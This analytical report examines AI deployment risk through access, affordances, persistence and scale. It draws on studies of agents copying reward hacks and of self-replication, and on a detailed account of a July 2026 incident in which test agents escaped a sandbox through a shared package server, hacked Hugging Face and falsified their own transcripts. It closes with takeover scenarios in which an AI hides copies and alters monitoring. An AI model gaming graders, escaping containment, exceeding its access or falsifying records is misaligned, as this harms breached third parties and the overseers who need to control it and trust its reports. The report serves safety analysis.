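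Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A mix of more accurate models may therefore protect less against shared errors than its variety suggests. Some of the agreement is probably harmless, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, or because the answer key is wrong. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

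Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded another, it gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. They also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants, about 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random.

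The same problem affects safeguards. If two independent reviewers each miss 1 in 100 dangerous actions, together they miss only 1 in 10,000. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and has the same blind spots, together they could still miss 1 in 100, and the second review would add no protection.

### Copies that influence one another

Copies that can see each other's work may also pick up behavior that they rarely show alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could be honest and submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

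Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

In the first round, 33% of agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents who saw the sentence and had an empty record, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who didn't see it.

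Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why they copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. But a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no labels marked anything as accepted. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of this gap may come from the neighbors' honest failures, since in another experiment, seeing teammates fail also made agents more likely to cheat.

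Warnings worked better than rejections. When honest agents in the networks posted messages about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted.

The effect had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. The habit therefore seems to have depended mostly on the text in the agent's context, which a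 reset would remove.

All the tasks were programming problems with a test that no honest solution could pass, so the temptation to cheat was strong. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, they can't show how often cheating would start in ordinary work. But the experiments show that testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate how much agents will cheat in a group. Agents' openness to one another's work can also help them cooperate, as about 1,200 did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

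### When more copies don't help

Running copies is expensive. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 4 Neon at $15 per million tokens of output. A copy that generated 50 tokens per second all year would cost about $24,000, not counting input. A million copies would cost $24 billion a year, about half of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. A developer running its own model would pay less than the list price but would still have to take chips from paying customers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold each year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold.

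The number of copies also differs from the number of human workers they could match. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks its models could already do, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. It started from about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks through 240,000 tokens in a working day, that is equivalent to 80 million people. If GPT-5 instead needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day of human software work, the total is 2.4 million to 24 million. The wide range comes mostly from uncertainty about how many tokens equal a day of human work, which counting copies can't resolve.

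If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, perhaps because each experiment depends on the last, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast as one copy would. Ten copies would finish it 5.3 times as fast, 100 copies 9.2 times and 1,000 copies 9.9 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It assumes that the copies coordinate perfectly, which they don't. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble retaining context and making decisions as a group, though those models are now old.

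Asking more copies for their opinion brings diminishing returns too, because averaging removes random errors but not shared ones. If the errors of *n* copies have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent copies. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand copies is about as reliable as that of two independent ones.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes a stronger argument about AI research. Copies of an AI researcher use chips that could otherwise run experiments, and experiments are what limits progress. The article concludes that a company should run no copies if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher. This seems too strong, since copies can also write code, find mistakes and design experiments that need less compute. But the article is right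 that another copy is worth running only if it does more good than an experiment on the same chips.

### Copies that spread on their own

Self-replication would let the number of copies grow without the developer choosing to run them or paying for them. An agent replicates itself when it transfers the model's weights and supporting software to another computer and starts a working copy there. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that tests the skills involved, found in 2025 that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they could already do many of the steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

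By May 2026, some models running as agents in a laboratory could, when told to, break into a test machine and set up a working copy of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*).

| Model | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 16% |
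| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so strictly speaking only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The rates also exclude runs in which a model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, across Canada, the US, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help after the first prompt.

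The targets were easy because each had a single known type of flaw, no defenses, and the powerful chips needed to run the copy. For copies to multiply, each one has to produce more than one successor on average. Success rates for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 6% by the third machine in a chain, and at that rate each copy would need about 17 suitable targets just to replace itself. Few computers have a spare data-center chip, and real owners would notice some of the attempts.

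*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), cited by Air and colleagues, found that more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves without instructions when they were running services under pressure. Starting another copy is a normal way to handle extra traffic, so this result is less alarming than it sounds.

In October 2026, Anthropic warned that the need for powerful chips might not last. *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company thinks small models may be months away from being able to replicate on small devices. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Reuters, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole replication process in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Reuters adds that models with fewer than 30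 billion parameters, which are the most likely to fit on small devices, struggled to finish.

In one experiment, Anthropic ran a small model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. Critics object that the tests were too simple and that the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). If the controlling model wasn't on the devices, the tests show that small devices can host a model, but not that a model running on them could spread.

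The developer couldn't shut down copies that had spread to other people's hardware, and other people have a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only about 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

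## A test case: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Two accounts appeared on August 26: a technical report by OpenAI and an independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The accounts contain enough detail to estimate how much each of the four dimensions contributed to the attack.

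### Early signs

The trouble began in training, when agents were given tasks they had no proper way to finish. According to OpenAI, on May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents, but it had no internet connection. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to get online through a package server it shared with other agents, and it left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent that was missing a data file guessed that other agents might have it and left a note on the server asking for it.

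Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login for installing software. By May 26, partly with the help of information on the board, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server.

Around that time, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the suspicious traffic to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the server. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, which also erased the board. The leaders handling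 the outage did not understand the board's significance.

### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7 and soon had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI's models had all failed at 198 of the tasks, and some of these are probably impossible because the flaw can't be used to get the flag. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

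The main board began on the evening of July 8, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, although OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it.

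The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were more interested in how the grader worked than in the test's solutions. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) had described the attack as an attempt to steal those solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the grader, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators had little time to check these classifications, and the two motives overlap, since records of earlier attempts might also reveal how the grader worked.

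On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal some of the company's internal credentials. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of connected computers). They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data.

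About 700 agents took part. Around 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, many stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. Nobody has explained why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Disclosure and detection

Hugging Face had detected the attack with its own AI-based monitoring. When the company disclosed the attack on July 16, it said autonomous agents had carried it out but did not know which model they ran on. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

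On July 19, a security alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI staff to the company's own agents, which were taking over part of its research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents gained administrator control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The agents had been back on the internet since July 8, 11 days before the alert.

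Some people distrusted the way OpenAI announced the attack. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the July 21 statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His criticism has some merit, because the statement emphasized the models' advanced abilities and credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity, but did not mention the warnings in May and June. Later evidence leaves little doubt that the attack was real and at least as serious as OpenAI first suggested.

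### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, although OpenAI had originally planned for two days. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third they had about 1,300 and discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which a two-day investigation would have missed. They found clear evidence of falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small tests, but more skillful falsification would have been harder to notice.

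The final set of transcripts was nearly complete. In a random sample of 100 messages from the board, the investigators could trace 99 to an agent whose transcript they had. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

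The investigators covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. They did not examine the message boards in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. OpenAI's account is the main source for these. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information, but the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about the text.

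### Would less access or fewer affordances have helped?

Nobody has rerun the incident with one dimension changed, so most of what follows is inference.

Access to the main model was already limited to a small number of OpenAI staff, who used it only for research. No user had asked for an attack, so giving fewer staff access would probably have made no difference unless it had excluded the people running the test. Releasing the model wouldn't have prevented the attack either. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had lowered that model's safeguards for the test even though it was available to the public.

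Affordances mattered much more. Officially, the agents could only install software and work on their tasks, but the package server made the internet and Hugging Face's servers reachable. On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the machine running its sandbox tried to go online directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got out only by going through the package server. Without this shared server, the agents would have needed another way out and another way to find one another. The attack would probably not have happened that week, though agents this skilled might have found a different weakness eventually. OpenAI has since removed the server from this environment. Supplying the software in advance would have made some tests less convenient, but that seems a minor drawback.

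OpenAI had also switched off many safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. Afterwards it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. In the technical report, OpenAI gives a similar figure for Codex, its coding product, and calls those experiments preliminary.

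If participation in the attack had fallen 100-fold, about seven agents would have joined instead of 700. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI published the ratio without the rates behind it, and "can fall" may describe the best case. Agents also recruited one another, so a smaller group might have shrunk further or never formed. But a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face, so seven could still have done damage. The production setup changes what agents tend to do, but it would have left the route through the package server open.

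Some safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks hacking, would have defeated the purpose of a test that measures how well a model hacks. But instructions to stay within the task, or a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning, would probably have interfered much less. OpenAI had such monitors but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the attack. An alert would also have helped only if people had acted on it, which they did not do on June 27.

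### Would less persistence or a smaller scale have helped?

The message board let separate runs build on one another's work. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder shared its notes with the new agent, which went on to direct work involving hundreds of agents. While it was active, the new agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. The board also preserved information that individual agents lost. After a technical reset erased its recent memory, one agent found messages on the board that it had written but no longer remembered.

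Wiping the server every day would have deprived the agents of shared credentials, tools and plans. It would probably also have prevented or delayed part of the attack on OpenAI. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator rights. But the agents had also stored files in an outside account, which a wipe of OpenAI's server wouldn't have deleted.

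A wipe doesn't remove what a model has learned, either. OpenAI's rebuild in early July erased the first board, and agents built a new one within about two days. OpenAI notes that these agents ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board existed. It also found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply during one of the model's training runs. The idea of leaving messages on the server had probably survived in the model's weights. If so, preventing the second board would have required retraining the model or closing the server to messages.

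The scale was "tens of thousands" of agents, which means at least 20,000. About 1,200 of them (at most 6%) used the board between July 8 and July 13, and the 700 in the attack were at most 3.5%. At those rates, a test with 20 agents would have included about one that was inclined to use the board, and it might have had no other agent to talk to, so a small test could have looked quite safe.

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in those few days. Their numbers let them do things that a single agent could not. They specialized, and some risked ruining their own task by running experiments to learn something useful for the others. They also drew one another into the attack. Of 533 agents that were on the board before the attack, over 90% joined it, much as agents in Vaid's experiments copied a teammate's cheating.

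Still, individual agents made the most important breakthroughs, so a few dozen agents might have broken into Hugging Face too. They would probably have done it later and got less far. Activity fell sharply after many agents stopped on July 12, which fits this view, but by then the agents had failed to find what they wanted about the grader, which may also explain the drop.

The amount of work each agent did may have mattered as much as the number of agents. OpenAI had given some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, to find the limits of their ability. Agents with more tokens were more likely to end up on the board. A smaller token budget for each agent might therefore have prevented much of the trouble even with the same number of agents, though it would also have made the test less informative.

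### Containment, training or loss of control

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. As of September, the attack was still the most severe case of its kind that OpenAI had found.

The attack can reasonably be called a failure of containment. OpenAI ran agents with exceptional hacking skills in an environment where one shared server connected them to each other and to the internet. Its staff then missed or dismissed several warnings. If the sandbox had held, the agents' interest in cheating would have affected only their test scores. But this explanation is incomplete, because the agents found previously unknown flaws in the server, and a company that relies on containment alone has to find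 every such flaw before its agents do.

The attack also depended on the agents' training, which had made them likely to try to get out. OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on apparently impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common during one of the main model's training runs, and that training had rewarded some of these attempts. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

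Many agents recognized that they were doing something wrong. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one reasoned, according to Wijk and colleagues. A few refused to join. Another agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and a peer vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). These objections rarely stopped any of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent tried to.

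This evidence makes training a better explanation than containment for why the attack began, but it doesn't fully separate the causes. OpenAI examined its own training runs, and a behavior that becomes more common during training may have several sources. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, so one company's sandbox or training method can't account for all of these cases.

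Others think that both explanations understate the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI wrongly considers the problem mostly prosaic. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that today's models could cause a loss of control, but most of its remedies are better sandboxes, monitoring and training.

Of the three investigators, Ajeya Cotra drew the strongest conclusion. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra compared the attack with the cheating known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file, and felt that the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra reasoned that another jump of the same size in the agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. They might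 then recruit newer models and disable the systems meant to catch them. As the company handed over more of its work and governments came to depend on its models, the agents could eventually gain control.

The incident supports the early steps of this argument much better than the later ones. It showed that agents meant to work alone can organize in large numbers, pass work to successors and sacrifice their own tasks for a shared project. But the aim of that project was to pass a test, and the investigators found many attempts to fool an automated grader and very few to hide anything from people. The agents left tens of thousands of readable messages, and they did not recover after many of them stopped on July 12. Describing the incident as "more than halfway" to a takeover also requires a single scale for measuring progress, and nobody has defined one.

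Cotra would reply that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been worried about human investigators instead of a grader. That is plausible, since falsified transcripts can mislead a person as well as a program, but the agents' behavior in July can't show whether it is true. In late August, Cotra expected that within about six months leading agents would be able to establish a hidden rogue deployment. The forecast runs to the end of February 2027 and will be hard to check, because the company wouldn't have noticed a successful deployment of that kind.

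## Which dimensions carry which risks

The four dimensions are easier to separate in imaginary cases than in a real incident such as the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at hacking and chemistry and fairly good at most other things. It could use the model in four ways:

- It keeps the weights in cold storage and runs no copies.
- It runs one instance for months, with administrator rights over the company's computers, its own notes and a single user.
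- It opens a chat service to 100 million people, in which the model has no tools and keeps nothing once a chat ends.
- It starts a swarm of 10,000 coding agents, which each work for ten minutes in a sandbox. They have no memories of their own, but they share a store of files, and one engineer sets their tasks.

AI deployment could lead to four kinds of harm. Misuse is harm a person causes with the model. Loss of control means a system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't readily stop it. Theft means someone takes the weights. Diffuse social harm is damage spread over very many people, such as lost skills or jobs. The ratings in the table are rough judgments that assume ordinary safeguards.

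| Case | Misuse | Loss of control | Theft | Diffuse social harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Very low: nobody can prompt a file | Very low: a file takes no actions | Medium: few people can reach the disk, but a thief gets everything | None: nobody uses the model |
| One long-lived instance | Medium: only one person to trust, but that person has great power | High: it can alter systems, keep plans and start copies | High: it may be able to reach the weights, and so may anyone who hijacks it | Low: it deals with one person |
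| 100 million chats | High: some users are attackers, though they get only text | Low: it can act only through people | Medium: the weights sit on many servers | High: small effects add up |
| Swarm with shared files | Medium: whoever directs it has a large workforce | High: agents can pool discoveries and continue one another's work | Medium: it depends on what the sandbox keeps out | Low: few people deal with it directly |

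The chat service and the long-lived instance have almost opposite risks. If the chatbot seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 of its 100 million users (an illustrative rate), 10,000 people would suffer without any attack. The long-lived instance can mislead only one user, but it could wipe the company's servers in an afternoon.

Diffuse harm is the hardest of the four to rate in advance. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that relying too much on chatbots erodes people's skills and that overuse changes how they socialize. Neither effect requires the model to have tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while many predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, had not happened when they wrote in 2025.

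### Changing one dimension at a time

The four cases differ in several ways at once, so changing one thing in a single case is a fairer test of whether the dimensions are separable.

| Change | Dimension | What changes most | What hardly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-lived instance gets 100 users | Access | Misuse rises | Loss of control |
| The long-lived instance loses its administrator rights | Affordances | Loss of control and theft fall | Diffuse harm |
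| The chat service starts to remember its users | Persistence | Diffuse harm rises | Theft |
| The swarm loses its shared files | Persistence | Loss of control falls | Diffuse harm |
| The swarm shrinks from 10,000 agents to ten | Scale | Loss of control falls | Theft by outsiders |

Each dimension affects more than one risk. Access most affects misuse and diffuse harm, while affordances most affect loss of control and theft by or through the model. The effects of persistence and scale depend heavily on access and affordances. Persistent notes, for example, make a chatbot more likely to flatter its user, but they could let an agent with administrator rights carry out a plan over weeks. A company can set the four dimensions separately, but because they interact, it can't work out the risk by assessing each one alone and adding up the results.

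### Is risk a product of the four?

Multiplication is a natural way to express this dependence:

risk = access × affordances × persistence × scale

The formula implies that the risk disappears if any one dimension is zero. A company would like this to be true, because it could then make a model safe by eliminating whichever dimension was easiest to eliminate.

Multiplying access, affordances, persistence and scale understates the risk from stored weights. The product is zero because nobody can prompt the model, it has no tools, no run leaves anything behind and no copies are running. But a thief who copies the files can choose new values for all four. If, for illustration, the chance of theft is 1% a year and the thief would cause $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year. Sharkey and colleagues expect expensive, highly capable systems to attract thieves, and they recommend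 tracking the location of every copy of such a system's weights.

The formula could use the values a deployment might reach rather than its current ones. The product for stored weights would then no longer be zero, because the thief's chips and tools would count. But hardly any deployment would have a factor of zero, and the product would depend mostly on the company's security, which isn't one of the four factors.

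The formula also fails for models in use. The chat service has no persistence, so its product is zero, yet a user might learn how to make a weapon in a single chat. A model in training could break out of its sandbox even if it has no users. Scale comes closest to working as the formula requires, because a model can't do anything if no copy of it is running. But that includes copies on the thief's computers, which the developer doesn't control.

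A better model adds up separate routes to harm and multiplies only within each route:

- misuse by customers = number of customers × share who are malicious × chance of getting past the safeguards × harm per success
- escape by an agent = number of runs × chance that an agent tries to get out × chance that it can × harm before someone stops it
- theft = chance of theft × harm the thief then causes

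Suppose the swarm makes 10,000 runs, an agent tries to get out in 1 run in 1,000, and 1 try in 100 succeeds. The company should expect 0.1 escapes. A perfect sandbox would reduce that to zero, but it would not stop a burglar or a dishonest employee. Multiplying these numbers can also underestimate the escapes. Agents that share files can make one another more likely to try, so ten times as many runs may produce more than ten times as many escapes.

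*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines an agent's efficacy as its ability to perceive and affect its environment. The efficacy rating combines how much the agent can change the environment with how consequential that environment is. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people.

| Impact within the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
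|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The top row works like a product because an agent that can only observe scores zero in every column. Below that row, the scores add, with each step down or to the right worth one point. Stored weights would presumably also score zero. That isn't an error, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy only a "loose proxy" for an agent's causal power and don't use it to measure the risk of theft. But a regulator who treated a zero as a reason to be less careful would make the same mistake as someone using the product formula.

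### Substitutes and stepping stones

A limit on one dimension may achieve little if another can take its place. Suppose the company worries about what an agent could do with unlimited time, so it stops every run after ten minutes. If each run has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in the sandbox, one agent making 300 attempts in a row would have a 95% chance of finding it within 50 hours. If 300 agents try at once, they have the same chance within ten minutes. Attempts by copies of one model aren't fully independent, so the real chance is probably lower, but the time limit still gives much less protection than it seems to.

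When each step of a task depends on the one before, extra copies of an agent can't replace a long run unless they can share their work. If a plan has 20 steps and each ten-minute run has time for one, agents without shared files will never get past the first step, however many the company starts, but 20 agents running in sequence with shared files could finish in 200 minutes. Shared files let agents continue each other's work, much as notes let a long-running agent continue its own, so switching off an agent's memory changes little if it can still write to a common folder. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used a package server as shared storage.

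People can also take the place of tools. The chat service can't send an email, but its users can, and among 100 million people someone will probably be willing to act on almost any suggestion. People are less reliable than tools, though, since they may refuse, misunderstand or report the request to the police.

Affordances can also let a system increase the other three dimensions. An agent that can start jobs on a cloud service can increase its own scale. If it can schedule a script or save a file, it can create persistence, and if it can both read the weights and upload files, it can give the whole world access to them. Sharkey and colleagues count a system copying itself out of the company as unintended distribution, alongside leaks and theft, and they expect more capable systems to be better at it.

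The effect is weaker in the other direction. A model without tools can't start another chat or obtain a password unless a person helps, even if it is running in a hundred million chats. More copies make it more likely that one will find a flaw, but only if they have tools to look for one. Affordances therefore deserve the closest attention when the danger comes from the model's own behavior. When the danger comes from people, access to the weights matters most, because whoever holds the weights can choose the tools, the memory and the number of copies.

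### The normal-technology argument

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also argue that permissions matter more than a model's capability. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which can still transform society. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think people can stop capability from turning into dangerous power, and they have little faith in alignment, or giving AI the right goals, as the main defense. In contrast, those with the usual fear, that AI will gain power as it becomes more capable and people will lose control of it, tend to doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment.

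Many of the controls they recommend come from older fields. Besides least privilege, they suggest circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when a measurement passes a safety threshold. They also suggest making actions reversible and having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. They don't rely much on having a person approve every action, because they expect reviewers to start approving actions without checking them. Anthropic later found something similar in its study of approval fatigue.

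In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, slow adoption gives these controls time to work. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important. They expect organizations to hand over consequential decisions only after a system has proved reliable in less critical work. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity, whose productivity gains were hard to find for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station.

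An AI company can make a new feature available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but use of the feature and the permissions that organizations grant usually grow more slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

To counter misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor look for defenses outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so much of the defense has to come from email filters and secure browsers. They also call for resilience, meaning that society should prepare to absorb shocks such as the theft of a model's weights or the release of a powerful open-weight model.

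Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero and that research could show that it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero, but their view of it leads them to worry more about inequality, job losses, surveillance and concentrated power, which people can cause with obedient AI.

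They acknowledge that their argument leaves out military AI. They also grant that a single agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, but they see such concentrated control as the larger problem.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, and they describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defenses, of which resilience is the most neglected. They give much more attention than before to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In their first tests, agents couldn't yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

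That attention makes sense because self-improvement is the argument's most vulnerable point. The 2025 guide argued that AI can't remove bottlenecks in the outside world by improving its own design, but it acknowledged in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### A few privileged instances

A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *ai is not normal technology*, objects that the conclusion doesn't follow from slow adoption, because AI's effects could arrive gradually at first whether or not AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. This seems logically right. Early sales figures can show how quickly shops and hospitals are changing, but not what a much more capable model would do inside the company that built it.

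Stix and colleagues describe a route to catastrophe that doesn't require shops or hospitals to adopt AI. In their hypothetical scenario, an AI company tells a highly advanced system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of the training process to a third, so the company gives it more computing power and independence. It then learns to work around obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal, and each success reinforces this behavior. Eventually it hides copies of itself, gains control of data centers, alters the monitoring and takes over the company. From there, it could attack critical infrastructure abroad.

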